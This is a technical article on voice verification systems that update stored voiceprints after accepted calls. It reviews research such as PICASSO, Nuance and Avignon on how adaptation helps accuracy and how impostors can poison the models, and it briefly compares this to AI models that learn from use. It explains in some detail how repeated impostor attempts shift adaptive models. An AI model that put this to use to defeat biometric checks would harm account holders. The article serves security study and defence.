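# Voice verification systems that update themselves after each accepted call, and what they show about AI systems that learn from their own use

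## How voice verification works and why stored voice models are updated

Voice verification automatically checks a person's claimed identity by the sound of their voice. A caller claims an identity, usually by keying in an account number, and a computer compares the caller's speech with a stored description of the voice of the person they claim to be. Engineers call this description a speaker model or voice template; banks tend to say "voiceprint". Voice verification differs from speech recognition, which works out what words someone said, and from speaker identification, which picks one speaker out of many.

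People's voices and telephones change over the years, so some systems update the stored voice model after each call they accept. This keeps the model current, but if the system accepts an impostor even once, the impostor's voice can affect the model. Specialists still disagree about whether updating makes voice verification more or less secure.

### One customer, from enrolment to a later call

A customer of the bank HSBC in Qatar enrols by telephone. According to HSBC's *Voice ID FAQs*, she needs her phone banking PIN and must repeat the passphrase "My voice is my password" until the system has three good recordings, with five attempts at most. The bank builds her speaker model from these recordings. On a later call she enters her account number and says the phrase again, and the system scores how closely the new recording matches the model. If two tries fail, the call goes to a human agent.

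Before scoring a recording, the system reduces it to features, which are numbers that describe the sound, because two recordings of the same phrase never match as raw sound. *Speaker Verification Using Adapted Gaussian Mixture Models* (Reynolds, Quatieri and Dunn, 2000) describes how MIT's Lincoln Laboratory did this. The laboratory's software cut the speech into overlapping 20-millisecond slices, one starting every 10 milliseconds, and threw away the slices that held only silence or noise. For each remaining slice, it computed how the energy of the sound was spread across the frequencies that a telephone line carries. Three seconds of speech thus became up to 300 short lists of numbers, one per slice.

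In this older design the speaker model is a statistical description of which feature lists the customer's speech tends to produce. Beside it stands a general model, which the laboratory trained on speech from many people. The score is a log-likelihood ratio:

score = log p(X | customer's model) − log p(X | general model)

Here X stands for the features of the new recording, and p(X | model) is their probability under a given model. Suppose the customer's model gives an average log-probability of −48 per slice and the general model gives −50. The score is 2, so her own model fits the speech better than the general one. An impostor whose speech gets −51 from her model and −50 from the general one scores −1. Subtracting cancels much of the effect of a noisy line, which lowers both terms.

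The Lincoln system built each speaker model from the general model, shifting only the parts for which the customer had supplied enough speech. The other parts stayed the same, so a sound she never made at enrolment did not count for or against her later.

Current systems mostly use neural networks instead. A network trained on recordings of many speakers turns a recording of any length into one list of numbers of fixed length, an embedding, in such a way that recordings of the same person come out similar. ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used network of this kind, produces 192 numbers. The speaker model can then be as simple as the average of the enrolment embeddings. *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* (2026), a review of the field, gives two common ways to compare embeddings: a statistical method known as PLDA, and cosine similarity, which is simpler. For a stored embedding c and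 a new embedding e,

score = (e · c) / (|e| |c|)

which is the cosine of the angle between the two lists when one treats them as arrows in space. Identical directions give 1, and unrelated ones give a value near 0.

In the last step, the system accepts the caller if the score reaches a threshold chosen by the operator. In Amazon Connect Voice ID, a call-centre service that Amazon scheduled for closure on 20 May 2026, the threshold was a whole number from 0 to 100, according to AWS's *AuthenticationConfiguration*.

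### Two kinds of error

The acceptance test can fail in two directions. The false acceptance rate is the share of impostor attempts that the system lets in, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine attempts that it refuses. An impostor here is anyone who claims an identity that is not theirs, whether casually or with preparation. Take an invented trial with 200 genuine calls and 100 impostor calls, scored by cosine similarity:

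| Threshold | Genuine calls refused | False rejection rate | Impostor calls accepted | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4 of 200 | 2% | 11 of 100 | 11% |
| 0.50 | 8 of 200 | 4% | 4 of 100 | 4% |
| 0.60 | 26 of 200 | 13% | 1 of 100 | 1% |

Raising the threshold rejects more impostors but also more customers. At a threshold of 0.50, the system accepts 4% of impostors and rejects 4% of customers. This shared rate is called the equal error rate (EER). Researchers like the EER because it summarizes a system in one number that does not depend on the choice of threshold. A bank has no particular reason to use the threshold where the rates are equal, and one that fears fraud more than complaints will set a higher threshold.

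In practice, the scores of customers and impostors overlap, so no threshold removes both errors. In *Model Adaptation for Speaker Verification*, published in Speech Technology Magazine, Kevin Farrell, an engineer at the speech company ScanSoft, described a test with about 25,000 spoken-password attempts. Impostor scores ran from 0 to 0.7 and genuine ones from 0.5 to 1.0, and the EER was 2.7%. Networks have since become far more accurate under good conditions. The largest network in *ReDimNet2* (2026) reaches an EER of 0.29% on VoxCeleb1-O, a standard test made from recordings of celebrities. Such figures are a poor guide to how well a system will recognize a customer who enrolled on another telephone three years ago.

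### Why a fixed model goes stale

Enrolment supplies very little speech. Three repetitions of a short phrase record only how the customer sounded on one telephone on one day. Shum, Dehak and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to capture every source of variation in a single session (*Unsupervised Speaker Adaptation based on the Cosine Similarity for Text-Independent Speaker Verification*). Several sessions would average out much of the noise.

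Voice verification becomes less accurate when a customer changes telephones. Reynolds and colleagues sorted their test calls by how closely the telephone matched the one used for enrolment. Accuracy was best when the customer called from the same number, presumably with the same handset. It was lower when she used a different number with the same type of microphone, and lower still when the microphone type also differed. A correction for handset type improved the results in all three groups, but a large gap remained. A speaker model describes the voice together with the distortions of the handset that recorded it, so the customer matches her model better on the old telephone than on a new one.

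HSBC tells customers that Voice ID works when they have an ordinary cold but may fail during a more severe illness. It also says that the system "will adapt" if a voice changes over the years, but does not explain whether this means changing the stored voiceprint.

Researchers have measured ageing more closely than any other cause. For *VoxAging*, Ai, Bao and colleagues (2025) gathered weekly recordings of 293 people from YouTube and Bilibili, over spans of up to 17 years, and tested seven speaker networks on them. On the 226 English speakers, the network that did best on a standard benchmark had an EER of 2.89% with no time gap, 3.24% after five years and 3.87% after ten. A weaker network's EER rose from 6.19% to 9.17%. Over ten years, the EER rose from 4.15% to 6.77% for women and from 3.54% to 4.09% for men. Accuracy barely declined for speakers over 60, but there were only ten of them.

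Marmor, Zulti and colleagues (2026), in *VoxKnesset*, found a steeper rise among members of the Israeli parliament, from 2.15% to 4.58% over 15 years for the strongest network. They caution that recording conditions probably changed over the same period, so it is hard to separate their effect from that of ageing. The same doubt applies to YouTube videos. In an older experiment, Kelly and Hansen (2015), in *Evaluation and calibration of short-term aging effects in speaker verification*, used speakers whom a research project had recorded at regular intervals under consistent conditions. The EER for men still rose from 2.4% to 4.4% as the gap grew from several months to three years. Their system predates today's networks, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but changes in equipment cannot easily explain the rise.

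An EER does not show who suffers from the errors. Finding out requires keeping the threshold fixed, as a bank would, and counting false acceptances and false rejections separately. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Voiceprints to User Entities*, using Mandarin recordings that volunteers made on their own telephones. They set the threshold so that about 2% of impostors were accepted shortly after enrolment.

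| Time since enrolment | Genuine attempts refused | Impostor attempts accepted | EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 days | 29.8% | 2.0% | 9.7% |
| 60–100 days | 40.7% | 1.8% | 11.2% |
| 365–450 days | 55.6% | 1.4% | 14.0% |

The refusal rates are so high partly because each speaker enrolled with a single utterance and later spoke in many different places and states of health. With a stronger network, refusals were much rarer but still rose from 5.19% on the first day to 12.96% in the period of 60 to 100 days. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Long-Term and Short-Term Time-Varying Speaker Verification*, had seen the same pattern in 90 days of recordings from the same collection. Genuine speakers' scores fell slowly, while impostors' scores fluctuated within a narrow range.

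So a stale model mainly causes problems for the customer it belongs to. Strangers are no more likely to match it, and may be slightly less likely. Security weakens indirectly, when an operator responds to complaints by lowering the threshold, which admits more impostors along with more customers.

### Three ways to respond

The simplest remedy is to enrol the customer again. In Amazon's service, an operator could do this by choosing the "OVERWRITE" setting, which replaced the stored voiceprint and its recordings with new ones, according to AWS's *EnrollmentConfig*. If the bank checks who is calling, re-enrolment leaves no doubt about what the model contains. But it takes the customer's time and has to be repeated. HSBC's *Voice ID FAQs* for the United Arab Emirates give this as the reason for excluding people under 18, whose changing voices would require them to enrol repeatedly.

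The alternative is adaptation, which changes the stored template after enrolment with data from normal use. In supervised adaptation, the system learns from a call only after something other than the voice, such as a PIN or an agent's security questions, has confirmed the caller's identity. Banks already have the means to do this. According to HSBC's *Voice ID Frequently Asked Questions*, a customer in Egypt whom Voice ID fails to recognise can use her PIN to have her access reset. A recording from such a call would be especially useful for adaptation because it captures the voice or telephone that the old model could not handle. But asking every caller for a PIN would defeat the purpose of voice verification.

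Unsupervised adaptation omits the confirmation and relies on the system's own match score. The system learns from any recording that scores high enough, often by including it in an average. The customer notices nothing, and the model stays accurate as her voice ages, as long as she calls often enough that her voice changes only slightly between calls. If her voice changes abruptly, her calls score below the threshold and the system learns nothing from them.

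Farrell compared unsupervised and supervised adaptation on his spoken-password data. Unsupervised adaptation cut the EER from 2.7% to 2.0%, while supervised adaptation cut it by more than half. Both used only recordings that scored above a threshold, but supervised adaptation also discarded every impostor. The difference in their results therefore shows how much accuracy is lost by not knowing who is speaking. Some impostor recordings get into the model, and a cautious threshold excludes genuine recordings that would have improved it. Farrell got the best unsupervised result with a threshold of 0.65, which was still below the highest impostor scores.

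The update threshold is the score an input must reach before it may change the template. It can be higher than the threshold for access, so that a middling score gets the caller in but leaves the template unchanged. A higher update threshold reduces the danger but doesn't remove its source, which is that the model being updated also determines which recordings may update it. If the model is good, it selects good recordings and gets better. If an impostor's recording has entered it, the next recording from the same impostor will tend to score higher and is therefore more likely to enter too. Shum and colleagues note more generally that each decision to include or exclude a recording affects all later decisions about that speaker.

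Zhang and colleagues observed this without any attacker. They simulated a spoken assistant that two people share and that keeps separate records for each, then asked it 4,113 personal questions in synthetic voices. With fixed voice models, the assistant refused 29 questions and never opened the wrong person's records. When it updated a model after every match, it refused only 5 questions but opened the wrong records 115 times. With a stricter threshold for updates (0.58, compared with 0.489 for a match), it refused 3 questions and never opened the wrong records. This result was sensitive to the threshold, though, and lowering it to 0.54 brought back 32 errors.

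The risk that a bank's system will learn from an impostor's voice depends on who is calling each account. Suppose the bank receives 100,000 calls, 100 of them from impostors, and both error rates are 4%. The system accepts about 4 impostors and about 96,000 genuine customers, so nearly every recording it learns from is genuine. But impostors don't spread their calls evenly across accounts. An impostor who repeatedly targets one customer may make a large share of the calls to that account, and the low average across the bank doesn't protect that customer.

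A false acceptance doesn't change a fixed voice model, so the harm occurs during that call and the next caller faces the same test. If the model adapts, the impostor's speech can remain in it, making the impostor's next attempt easier and possibly making the model match its owner's voice less well. Poisoning by acceptance means corrupting a system that learns from accepted inputs by getting it to accept harmful ones.

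AI models can likewise change through use. A developer can use data from deployment to retrain a model's weights, the numbers inside a neural network that determine its behaviour. An AI agent can also change through memory, which is text or records that it saves in one session and reads in later ones, while its weights stay the same.

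## The PICASSO experiment: impostors accepted during adaptation

PICASSO was a European research project on voice verification for telephone services. Its software resembled that of an earlier project, CAVE, which aimed to protect telephone banking and calling cards from fraud, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects. PICASSO typically allowed two enrolment sessions, with two repetitions of a phrase in each. In *Behavior of a Bayesian adaptation method for incremental enrollment in speaker verification*, Fredouille, Mariéthoz and colleagues (2000) asked whether recordings from later calls could improve speaker models built from so little speech, and what would happen if some callers were impostors.

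The experiment used recordings of 94 people saying 17 command words, taken from PolyVar, a collection of Swiss French telephone speech. Recordings of 56 people were used to build the general model. The other 38 people, in two groups of 19, served as customers and as one another's impostors. Each customer had a separate model for each word, initially built from two sessions.

### Averaging old speech with new

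The models were hidden Markov models, which divide a word into a sequence of short stretches called states, here two for each speech sound. For every state, the model holds the average of the feature lists that belong to it and a measure of how widely they vary. When a new recording qualifies for an update, the software matches its slices to the states and then moves each state's average:

new mean = (n_old × old mean + n_new × mean of the new slices) / (n_old + n_new)

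The two n's are the number of slices used to compute the old mean and the number in the new recording. Suppose one feature averages 10 over 40 old slices and 13 over 20 new ones. The updated mean is (40 × 10 + 20 × 13) / 60 = 11, a third of the way from the old mean to the new recording's mean, because the new recording supplies a third of the slices. The experiments updated only the means, not the measures of variation.

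Mokbel and Collin (1999), in *Incremental enrolment of speech recognizers*, devised this method for systems without the memory to keep old recordings, because the old mean and its count are enough to compute the update. They also noticed that the initial data strongly influence how a model develops. This follows from the formula, since the enrolment slices stay in the average permanently.

The formula weights speech only by quantity, so a recording that barely qualifies counts as much toward the updated model as an equally long one that matches well. Engineers at Nuance and in Avignon addressed this weakness by weighting updates by confidence.

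Fredouille and colleagues first tested the update on speech known to be the customer's. Models that started from two sessions and added three more, one at a time, did about as well as models built from all five sessions at once, and both did clearly better than the two-session models. Any further loss of accuracy in unsupervised adaptation would therefore have to come from choosing the wrong recordings.

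### Impostors at random and impostors first

The researchers counted the wrong choices with two error rates that mirror the usual ones. The false adaptation acceptance rate is the share of impostor attempts that the system uses to update the model. The false adaptation rejection rate is the share of genuine attempts that it declines to use. The researchers took the unweighted average of the two, although a bank might well consider a false adaptation acceptance the worse mistake.

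They then ran the same 6,478 genuine and 11,628 impostor attempts through the system in two orders, with the same update threshold. In protocol P0, genuine and impostor attempts arrived in a random mixture. In protocol P1, all the impostor attempts came first, to simulate a massive attack on newly enrolled customers.

| | P0: random order | P1: impostors first |
|---|---|---|
| False adaptation acceptance | 6.8% | 13.8% |
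| False adaptation rejection | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| Average of the two | 6.8% | 8.6% |

The system learned from about 790 impostor recordings in P0 and 1,600 in P1. These made up roughly 12% and 20% of all the recordings it learned from.

Fredouille and colleagues had expected a drastic decline in performance in P1 but didn't find one. The EER was higher than in P0, but in both protocols the adapted models performed better than the models left unchanged after two sessions. That is a fairly strong result for adaptation, because nearly two thirds of the attempts came from impostors, a far larger share than a bank would normally see.

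The researchers took the halved rate of false adaptation rejections as a sign that the impostor speech had made the models more "acceptant", so that both customers and impostors got through more easily. Adaptation can have this effect even when most of the speech is genuine. In *An Adaptive Speaker Verification System*, Mirghafori and Heck (2002) found that after eight rounds of adaptation in which seven of every eight recordings were genuine, scores had risen for both customers and impostors, and the false acceptance rate at a fixed threshold had gone from 1.10% to 4.23%.

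Corruption could explain why false adaptation acceptances doubled, but so could weaker models at the time of the impostor attempts. In P1, every impostor attempt took place before the customer's first call, when the model was based on two sessions and was at its weakest. In P0, many impostors were tested against a model that genuine calls had already improved. Counting the impostors that the unadapted models would have accepted at the same threshold would separate the two effects, but the published results don't include that count.

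The researchers chose the update threshold with hindsight, to make the average error as small as possible. A bank has to set its threshold before it knows which callers are impostors, so it would probably do somewhat worse.

### One impostor, accepted five times

Protocol P2 replaced the crowd of impostors with a single person. For each customer, the experiment had four phases:

1. One impostor makes five attempts, and the system learns from all of them.
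2. The researchers test the model with genuine and impostor attempts, without further learning.
3. The customer makes five attempts, and the system learns from all of these too.
4. The researchers test the model again.

Every speaker acted as the impostor against all the other customers. There were 221,293 genuine and 470,934 impostor attempts across all the phases. The researchers guaranteed that all five attacks succeeded by setting the update threshold to minus infinity, which switched off the check on what the system learned.

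Five updates from one impostor more than doubled the EER compared with the original enrolment models. Fredouille and colleagues call the damage "laboriously reversible". Five genuine updates afterwards lowered the EER, but not to its original level, so the customer would have been better off with a model that never changed.

The formula explains why the repair is slow. Suppose that all recordings are equally long and that the customer enrolled with two of them. After five impostor recordings, the impostor's share of the average is 5/7, or 71%. Five genuine calls add five recordings to the total but take none away, so the impostor's share is still 5/12, or 42%. In general, with e enrolment recordings, m impostor recordings and g later genuine ones,

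impostor's share = m / (e + m + g)

| Stage | Two enrolment recordings | Ten enrolment recordings |
|---|---|---|
| After five impostor recordings | 71% | 33% |
| After 5 genuine calls | 42% | 25% |
| After 20 genuine calls | 19% | 14% |
| After 43 genuine calls | 10% | 9% |

These are shares of an average and don't translate directly into error rates, so a model that is 42% impostor does not accept the impostor 42% of the time. The table does show that a longer enrolment limits the initial damage, and that the last traces of the impostor take a long time to dilute in either case. A customer who calls once a month would need more than three and a half years to make 43 calls. The table also assumes that the system accepts and learns from every call, as P2 did. With a working update threshold, a corrupted model may reject its owner's recordings, which would delay its repair.

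The timing of an attack matters for the same reason. If the customer has already made 98 genuine calls, her model is built from 100 recordings, and five more from an impostor would make up less than 5% of the total. But such a model also adapts slowly when the customer's own voice changes.

A system can avoid this by giving each new recording a fixed weight. Sholokhov, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Baselines and Protocols for Household Speaker Recognition*, tested both kinds of update on neural embeddings, including one that gave each new recording a 10% weight in the average. At that weight, five impostor recordings would make up about 41% of the model, and 14 genuine ones would then reduce their share to below 10%. The model recovers faster, but it never becomes harder to shift, however long the customer has been calling.

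### How far the P2 result reaches

Fredouille and colleagues describe P2 as a worst case, since a real system would turn away many of the attempts. If each attempt had an independent 13.8% chance of success, as in P1, an impostor would succeed five times in a row about once in 20,000 tries. The true chance is higher, because an impostor who sounds enough like the customer to get in once is likely to get in again, and each success shifts the model further towards the impostor. P2 measures the damage after five successes but not how often they would happen.

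The experiment probably also exaggerates how far each accepted recording moves the model, because with the check switched off, the system learned from impostors who sounded nothing like the customer. An impostor who gets past a real threshold must already resemble the stored voice, and averaging in a similar voice changes the model less. However, unlike the attackers in a later study of face templates in Cagliari, these impostors did not prepare their samples to exploit the update.

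Two details of the scoring affect the size of the effect. The error rates after the attack include the five attack attempts as well as the tests that followed, and the final error rates include the customer's five calls. The first of those calls came when the model was at its worst, so the final figure somewhat overstates the damage remaining after the fifth. The researchers also pooled all the impostors in the tests, so their results show that the models became worse at telling customers from impostors in general. They don't show how much more easily the original attacker could get in a sixth time, which a bank would most want to know.

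P2 differs from P1 in two ways: all the impostor attempts came from a single voice, and the system accepted every one without a check. Using a single voice presumably increased the harm, because different voices pull an average in different directions and partly cancel out. The experiment can't show how much of the harm came from using one voice and how much from the missing check.

### How good the first model has to be

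Despite P2, Fredouille and colleagues concluded that adaptation is viable, provided the initial model is reliable enough to limit how much impostor speech gets in. They left methods for detecting large shifts in a model to future work. They didn't say how reliable the initial model must be, and their experiments couldn't show this because every customer started with two sessions.

In *Supervised and Unsupervised Speaker Adaptation in the NIST 2005 Speaker Recognition Evaluation*, Hansen, Slyh and Anderson (2006) later used nearly the same update as PICASSO, but limited the weight of a new recording to between 10% and 50%. They tested it in an evaluation run by NIST, the US standards institute. The customers had enrolled with very different amounts of speech, and about ten in every eleven attempts came from impostors.

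| Enrolment speech | Impostors' share of recordings learned | EER without adaptation | EER, unsupervised | EER, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 15% | 20.75% | 26.66% | 13.38% |
| One conversation | 7% | 10.73% | 10.51% | 6.85% |
| Eight conversations | 3% | 7.32% | 5.84% | 4.80% |

For models built from eight conversations, unsupervised adaptation achieved more than half of the improvement possible with confirmed identities. For models built from ten seconds of speech, it made the EER considerably worse, even though they had the most room to improve. The count-weighted formula partly explains this. Each new recording was one side of a telephone conversation, often two minutes of speech, so by count alone it would have made up over 90% of a ten-second model. Even with the limit, one wrongly accepted recording could make up more than half of the model.

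The ten-second result depends on the measure, however. NIST's own cost measure in effect counts a percentage point of false acceptances about ten times as heavily as one of false rejections, so it favors a strict threshold. On that measure, unsupervised adaptation helped in all three groups, including the one with the weakest models.

van Leeuwen (2005), in *Speaker adaptation in the NIST speaker recognition evaluation 2004*, came to much the same view as the PICASSO researchers after adaptation had brought hardly any benefit in the previous year's evaluation. A system needs a minimum level of accuracy before adaptation improves it, and van Leeuwen, too, found a gain for speakers with eight conversations of enrolment speech. A large number of impostors is not fatal in itself. In *Unsupervised Online Adaptation for Speaker Verification over the Telephone* (Barras, Meignier and Gauvain, 2004),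 impostors made more than 90% of the attempts, and adaptation still lowered the detection cost from 0.33 to 0.25.

To apply this condition, an operator has to know which models are good enough to update. In *On model quality and evaluation in speaker verification*, Koolwaaij, Boves and colleagues (2000) argued that working systems need an indication of each newly enrolled model's quality, so that they can request more speech or a new enrolment where necessary. Operators could use the same indication to decide when adaptation may begin.

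Neural networks have made the first model much better, but the condition still applies. Sholokhov and colleagues simulated households that share a device, with guests as the impostors. With an ECAPA-TDNN network, simple averaging of accepted recordings cut the EER against guests from 4.13% to 3.08%. With an older network whose scoring method was poorly suited to the recordings, the same procedure raised the EER from 9.64% to 17.57%, although perfectly chosen updates would have lowered it to 8.03%. Household members and guests spoke in random order, as in P0. The researchers left to future work the effect of a different order, which Fredouille and colleagues had tested in P1.

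## Weighting each update by confidence: the Nuance and Avignon systems

The PICASSO update weighted accepted recordings only by their length. An accepted impostor usually passes the update threshold by a small margin, so a system can limit the damage by learning less from recordings that score just above the threshold. Engineers at Nuance, a speech company in Menlo Park, California, made the size of each update depend on the score. Researchers in Avignon dropped the update threshold and updated the model with every recording, weighted by the probability that the recording was genuine.

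### How the Nuance weight works

Heck and Mirghafori (2000), in *On-Line Unsupervised Adaptation in Speaker Verification*, used a log-likelihood ratio as the match score, as the Lincoln Laboratory had, and converted it into a weight between 0 and 1:

W = 1 − exp(−(score − threshold)² / 2b²)

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and b sets how quickly the weight rises with the score. A recording at the threshold gets a weight of 0, so it changes nothing. One that scores b above the threshold counts as 0.39 of a recording. If b were zero, every accepted recording would count fully, as in PICASSO. With a large b, a recording must score well above the threshold to count for much.

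Suppose a customer enrolled with three recordings and an impostor then gets in repeatedly, with the same score each time. If all recordings are equally long, the impostor's share of the model is as follows.

| Impostor's score above the threshold | Weight | Share after one acceptance | Share after five |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½b | 0.12 | 4% | 16% |
| b | 0.39 | 12% | 40% |
| 2b | 0.86 | 22% | 59% |
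| 3b | 0.99 | 25% | 62% |
| Any score, with equal weights | 1 | 25% | 63% |

The weight protects most against impostors who barely pass the threshold, and offers almost no protection against those who score 3b above it. The example also overstates the protection, because the impostor's score, and therefore the weight, would tend to rise after each acceptance.

The Nuance system also had a forgetting factor, F, a number between 0 and 1 that lets the model follow a voice as it changes over months and years. For each part of the model, the system stores running totals of the speech it has learned from. At each update it shrinks the old totals before adding the new recording. Leaving out some smoothing constants, the rule is:

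new total = (1 − F) × old total + W × total from the new recording

With F = 0 the model keeps everything, and with F = 1 it keeps only the latest recording. Heck and Mirghafori report no value for F. If it were 0.05, the totals from enrolment would fall to about half their original size after 14 updates, and an impostor's recording would fade at the same rate. The totals would eventually level off at about 20 recordings' worth, and each new fully weighted recording would then make up 5% of the model, much as with the fixed weight that Sholokhov and colleagues tested.

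As written, the rule shrinks the old totals through forgetting even when W is close to zero. A series of barely accepted calls would therefore leave the model's averages almost unchanged but make them easier for the next recording to move.

Weighting updates by score works poorly when a customer changes telephones, because her score drops just when the system has the most to learn from her. Nuance's engineers addressed this by having the system detect the handset type and convert her model to suit it. The conversion shifts each average in her model by the difference between two general models, one for each handset type. After the call, the system converts what it has learned back to the original handset type and adds it to the stored model, so a call from a mobile phone can also improve recognition on a landline. In a test with confirmed identities, four updates cut the EER from 7.14% to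 2.67% with this method, and to 3.07% with separate records for each handset type.

### The test on Japanese digits

The main experiment used recordings of 40 speakers, who had each made two landline and two mobile calls and read out strings of Japanese digits. Heck and Mirghafori trained 5,222 speaker models on these recordings, each on a different combination of digit strings. Having so many models makes the averages steadier, but 40 speakers are too few to give much idea of how results would vary among a bank's customers.

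Each model went through eight rounds. In each round the system received one new recording for the model, and the researchers then tested the model on recordings they had held back. Seven of the eight new recordings came from the customer and one came from an impostor. The impostor's round varied between models, so an eighth of the models received an impostor's recording in each round.

Heck and Mirghafori (2001), in the second part of *On-Line Unsupervised Adaptation in Speaker Verification*, broke the results down further:

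| Recordings offered | EER, confirmed identity | EER, unsupervised | EER, unsupervised with better smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.67% | 5.67% | 4.33% |
| 1 | 3.01% | 4.50% | 4.09% |
| 4 | 1.67% | 3.15% | 3.02% |
| 7 | 0.91% | 2.38% | 2.27% |
| 8 | – | 2.35% | 2.21% |

The engineers' main result was a 61% fall in the EER, from 5.67% to 2.21%, but part of it came from their smoothing method. This method adjusted the averages in a model quickly and adjusted how widely the features vary more slowly, because that takes more speech to estimate. The smoothing alone lowered the EER at enrolment to 4.33%, and updating then roughly halved it. Without the better smoothing, updating cut the EER by 59%, from 5.67% to 2.35%.

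When the speakers' identities were confirmed, the EER fell to 0.91% after seven recordings. The unsupervised system was still above 2% at that point, so not knowing who was speaking more than doubled the error rate.

None of these figures isolates the effect of the confidence weight. To measure it, the engineers ran a second experiment of the same size on other data, once with equal weights and once with confidence weights. They set b to 0.4 and the threshold to zero, which is lenient because it accepts any speech that fits the customer's model better than the general one.

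Both versions started at an EER of 5.37% and improved almost equally for four rounds, to 3.68% and 3.64%. After that, the version with equal weights almost stopped improving and ended at 3.54%, while the weighted version reached 3.00%. By then every model had been exposed to its one impostor, and the engineers could separate the models that had updated on the impostor's speech from those that had not.

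| EER after eight rounds | Equal weights | Confidence weights |
|---|---|---|
| Models that learned from an impostor | 6.32% | 4.83% |
| Models that did not | 1.86% | 2.05% |
| All models | 3.54% | 3.00% |

The corrupted models did far worse than the others in both versions. Some of that gap probably existed before the attack, because a weak model is more likely to accept an impostor. Comparing the two versions is therefore more informative. Confidence weights removed about a quarter of the corrupted models' errors. Even with the weights, these models had an EER of 4.83%, not far below the average at enrolment, although their customers had by then made seven genuine attempts.

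The weights slightly harmed the other models, because genuine recordings with mediocre scores also counted for less. They lower the average error rate only when more than about one model in nine has learned from an impostor, and few banks would see that many. A bank might still choose the weights, because the harm they do is small and spread over all customers, while the damage from an impostor falls on one.

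### Impostors who score well

The weight depends on how well a recording fits the model, not on who made it. With the engineers' settings, a recording that scores 1.2 gets 99% of full weight whether it comes from the customer, someone who happens to sound like her or a cloned voice. If the customer herself called on a poor line, her recording might score 0.4 and get 39%, so the system would learn less from her than from an impostor who scored 1.2.

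The Nuance tests exposed each model to only one impostor recording, so they didn't cover repeated attempts by one person. Fredouille and colleagues had found that five accepted recordings from one impostor more than doubled the EER. Confidence weights would presumably have reduced that increase, since many of the PICASSO impostors sounded nothing like the customer, but they would help much less against a persistent impostor with a similar voice.

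Nuance also applied for a US patent on the method in March 2001 and received it in October 2004. In the patent, *Method and system for on-line unsupervised adaptation in speaker verification*, Heck and Mirghafori claim updates whose "degree of aggressiveness" depends on the confidence score. The description adds that a very high score may lead to no update, because the model already seems accurate. This contradicts the formula in the same patent, in which the weight keeps rising towards 1.

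The contradictory remark is arguably the better idea for security. A weight that fell again at very high scores would do little harm to a genuine customer, since the model already fits her speech, and it would keep an excellent imitation from having the most influence on the model. Neither Nuance paper tested such a weight.

### Avignon: learning from every recording

Jean-François Bonastre, one of the PICASSO researchers, and colleagues in Avignon updated the customer's model with every test recording, without deciding whether it came from the customer or an impostor. They weighted each recording by the estimated probability that it was genuine (Preti, Bonastre and colleagues, 2007, *Confidence measure based unsupervised target model adaptation for speaker verification*).

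A possible advantage of the Avignon method is that genuine recordings with low scores would still contribute to the update. In the experiments by Hansen and colleagues, a system with a fixed threshold skipped 51% of the genuine recordings when customers had enrolled with ten seconds of speech, and 20% even when they had enrolled with eight conversations.

However, a score alone doesn't determine the probability that a recording is genuine. One also has to assume how common impostors are. By Bayes' rule,

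odds that the recording is genuine = (share of genuine attempts / share of impostor attempts) × (probability of this score from a customer / probability of this score from an impostor)

The next table applies the rule to a hypothetical test in which impostors make ten of every eleven attempts, and to a hypothetical bank where they make one call in a thousand.

| The score is | Probability genuine, in the test | Probability genuine, at the bank |
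|---|---|---|
| 10 times likelier from the customer | 50% | 99.99% |
| equally likely from either | 9% | 99.9% |
| 10 times likelier from an impostor | 1% | 99% |

At the bank, even a recording that sounds much more like an impostor than the customer would get almost full weight. This is correct on average, because nearly all poor matches there come from customers with colds or bad phone lines, but it is badly wrong for an account that an impostor has targeted. To protect such accounts, a bank that used this method would have to assume far more impostors than it actually sees, or estimate the risk for each account separately.

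Learning from every recording also removes a protection that a threshold provides. In the Nuance system, a refused caller did not change the model. If every recording counts, an impostor can influence the model without ever being accepted. One failed attempt may have a tiny effect, but repeated attempts add up. If ten impostor recordings had a weight of 2% each and one genuine recording had a weight of 90%, the impostor recordings would supply 18% of the new material. The method therefore needs weights very close to zero for poor matches, and a bank would need to limit the number of failed attempts.

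### Results in the NIST evaluations

The Avignon researchers tested their methods on data from NIST's speaker recognition evaluations. From 2004, the evaluations included an optional track for unsupervised adaptation, in which a system processed the test recordings in a set order and could update a customer's model after each one. In the 2005 version, which Hansen and colleagues used, a model built from one conversation was tested on an average of about 49 attempts, only about four of them genuine.

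Adaptation helped Barras and colleagues on data from 2002 but hardly helped van Leeuwen in the 2004 evaluation. Hansen and colleagues suggest that the change in data explains the difference. The 2002 recordings were all in English and came from mobile phones, while those from 2004 included landlines and other languages, and van Leeuwen had set part of the system using the older data. Van Leeuwen concluded that a system must be well calibrated as well as accurate, meaning that its scores must support correct decisions at a threshold chosen in advance.

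*A Continuous Unsupervised Adaptation Method For Speaker Verification* (Preti, Bonastre and Capman, 2007) reported that learning from every recording in the 2005 data cut NIST's detection cost, the measure that favours strict thresholds, by 15% and the EER by 35%. In the tests by Preti, Bonastre and colleagues on the 2005 and 2006 evaluations, the reductions were 27% and 37%.

They then added latent factor analysis, which estimates how much of a recording's sound comes from the telephone and the occasion and removes that part. With this added, adaptation cut the cost by 20% and the EER by only 12.5%. Much of the earlier system's gain from new recordings had probably come from learning about the customer's telephones, which factor analysis made less necessary. *Combining Continuous Progressive Model Adaptation and Factor Analysis for Speaker Verification* describes a later system that used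 the confidence weights within the factor analysis itself. That system improved on its baseline by 50% on the 2005 data.

These results don't show how the method would perform under attack, because none of NIST's impostors was trying to shift a model. They were ordinary speakers whose recordings NIST had paired with other people's models. Other researchers could repeat the work because Bonastre, Scheffer and colleagues released open-source speaker recognition software with unsupervised adaptation in *ALIZE/spkdet* (2008).

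### Why updating call by call is harder

Before developing the continuous method, Preti and Bonastre compared two ways of updating the model on the 2005 data in *Unsupervised model adaptation for speaker verification* (2006). One updated the model after each test recording. The other collected a batch of recordings and adapted the model with them before computing the final score for any of them. Batch updating brought a clear benefit when there was enough test data, but updating one recording at a time proved intrinsically difficult.

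Timing probably explains part of the difference. If the system updates after each call, a customer who makes four genuine attempts gains nothing from adaptation on the first, and on the fourth she gains from at most three earlier recordings. If it updates in a batch, all four scores benefit from all the recordings.

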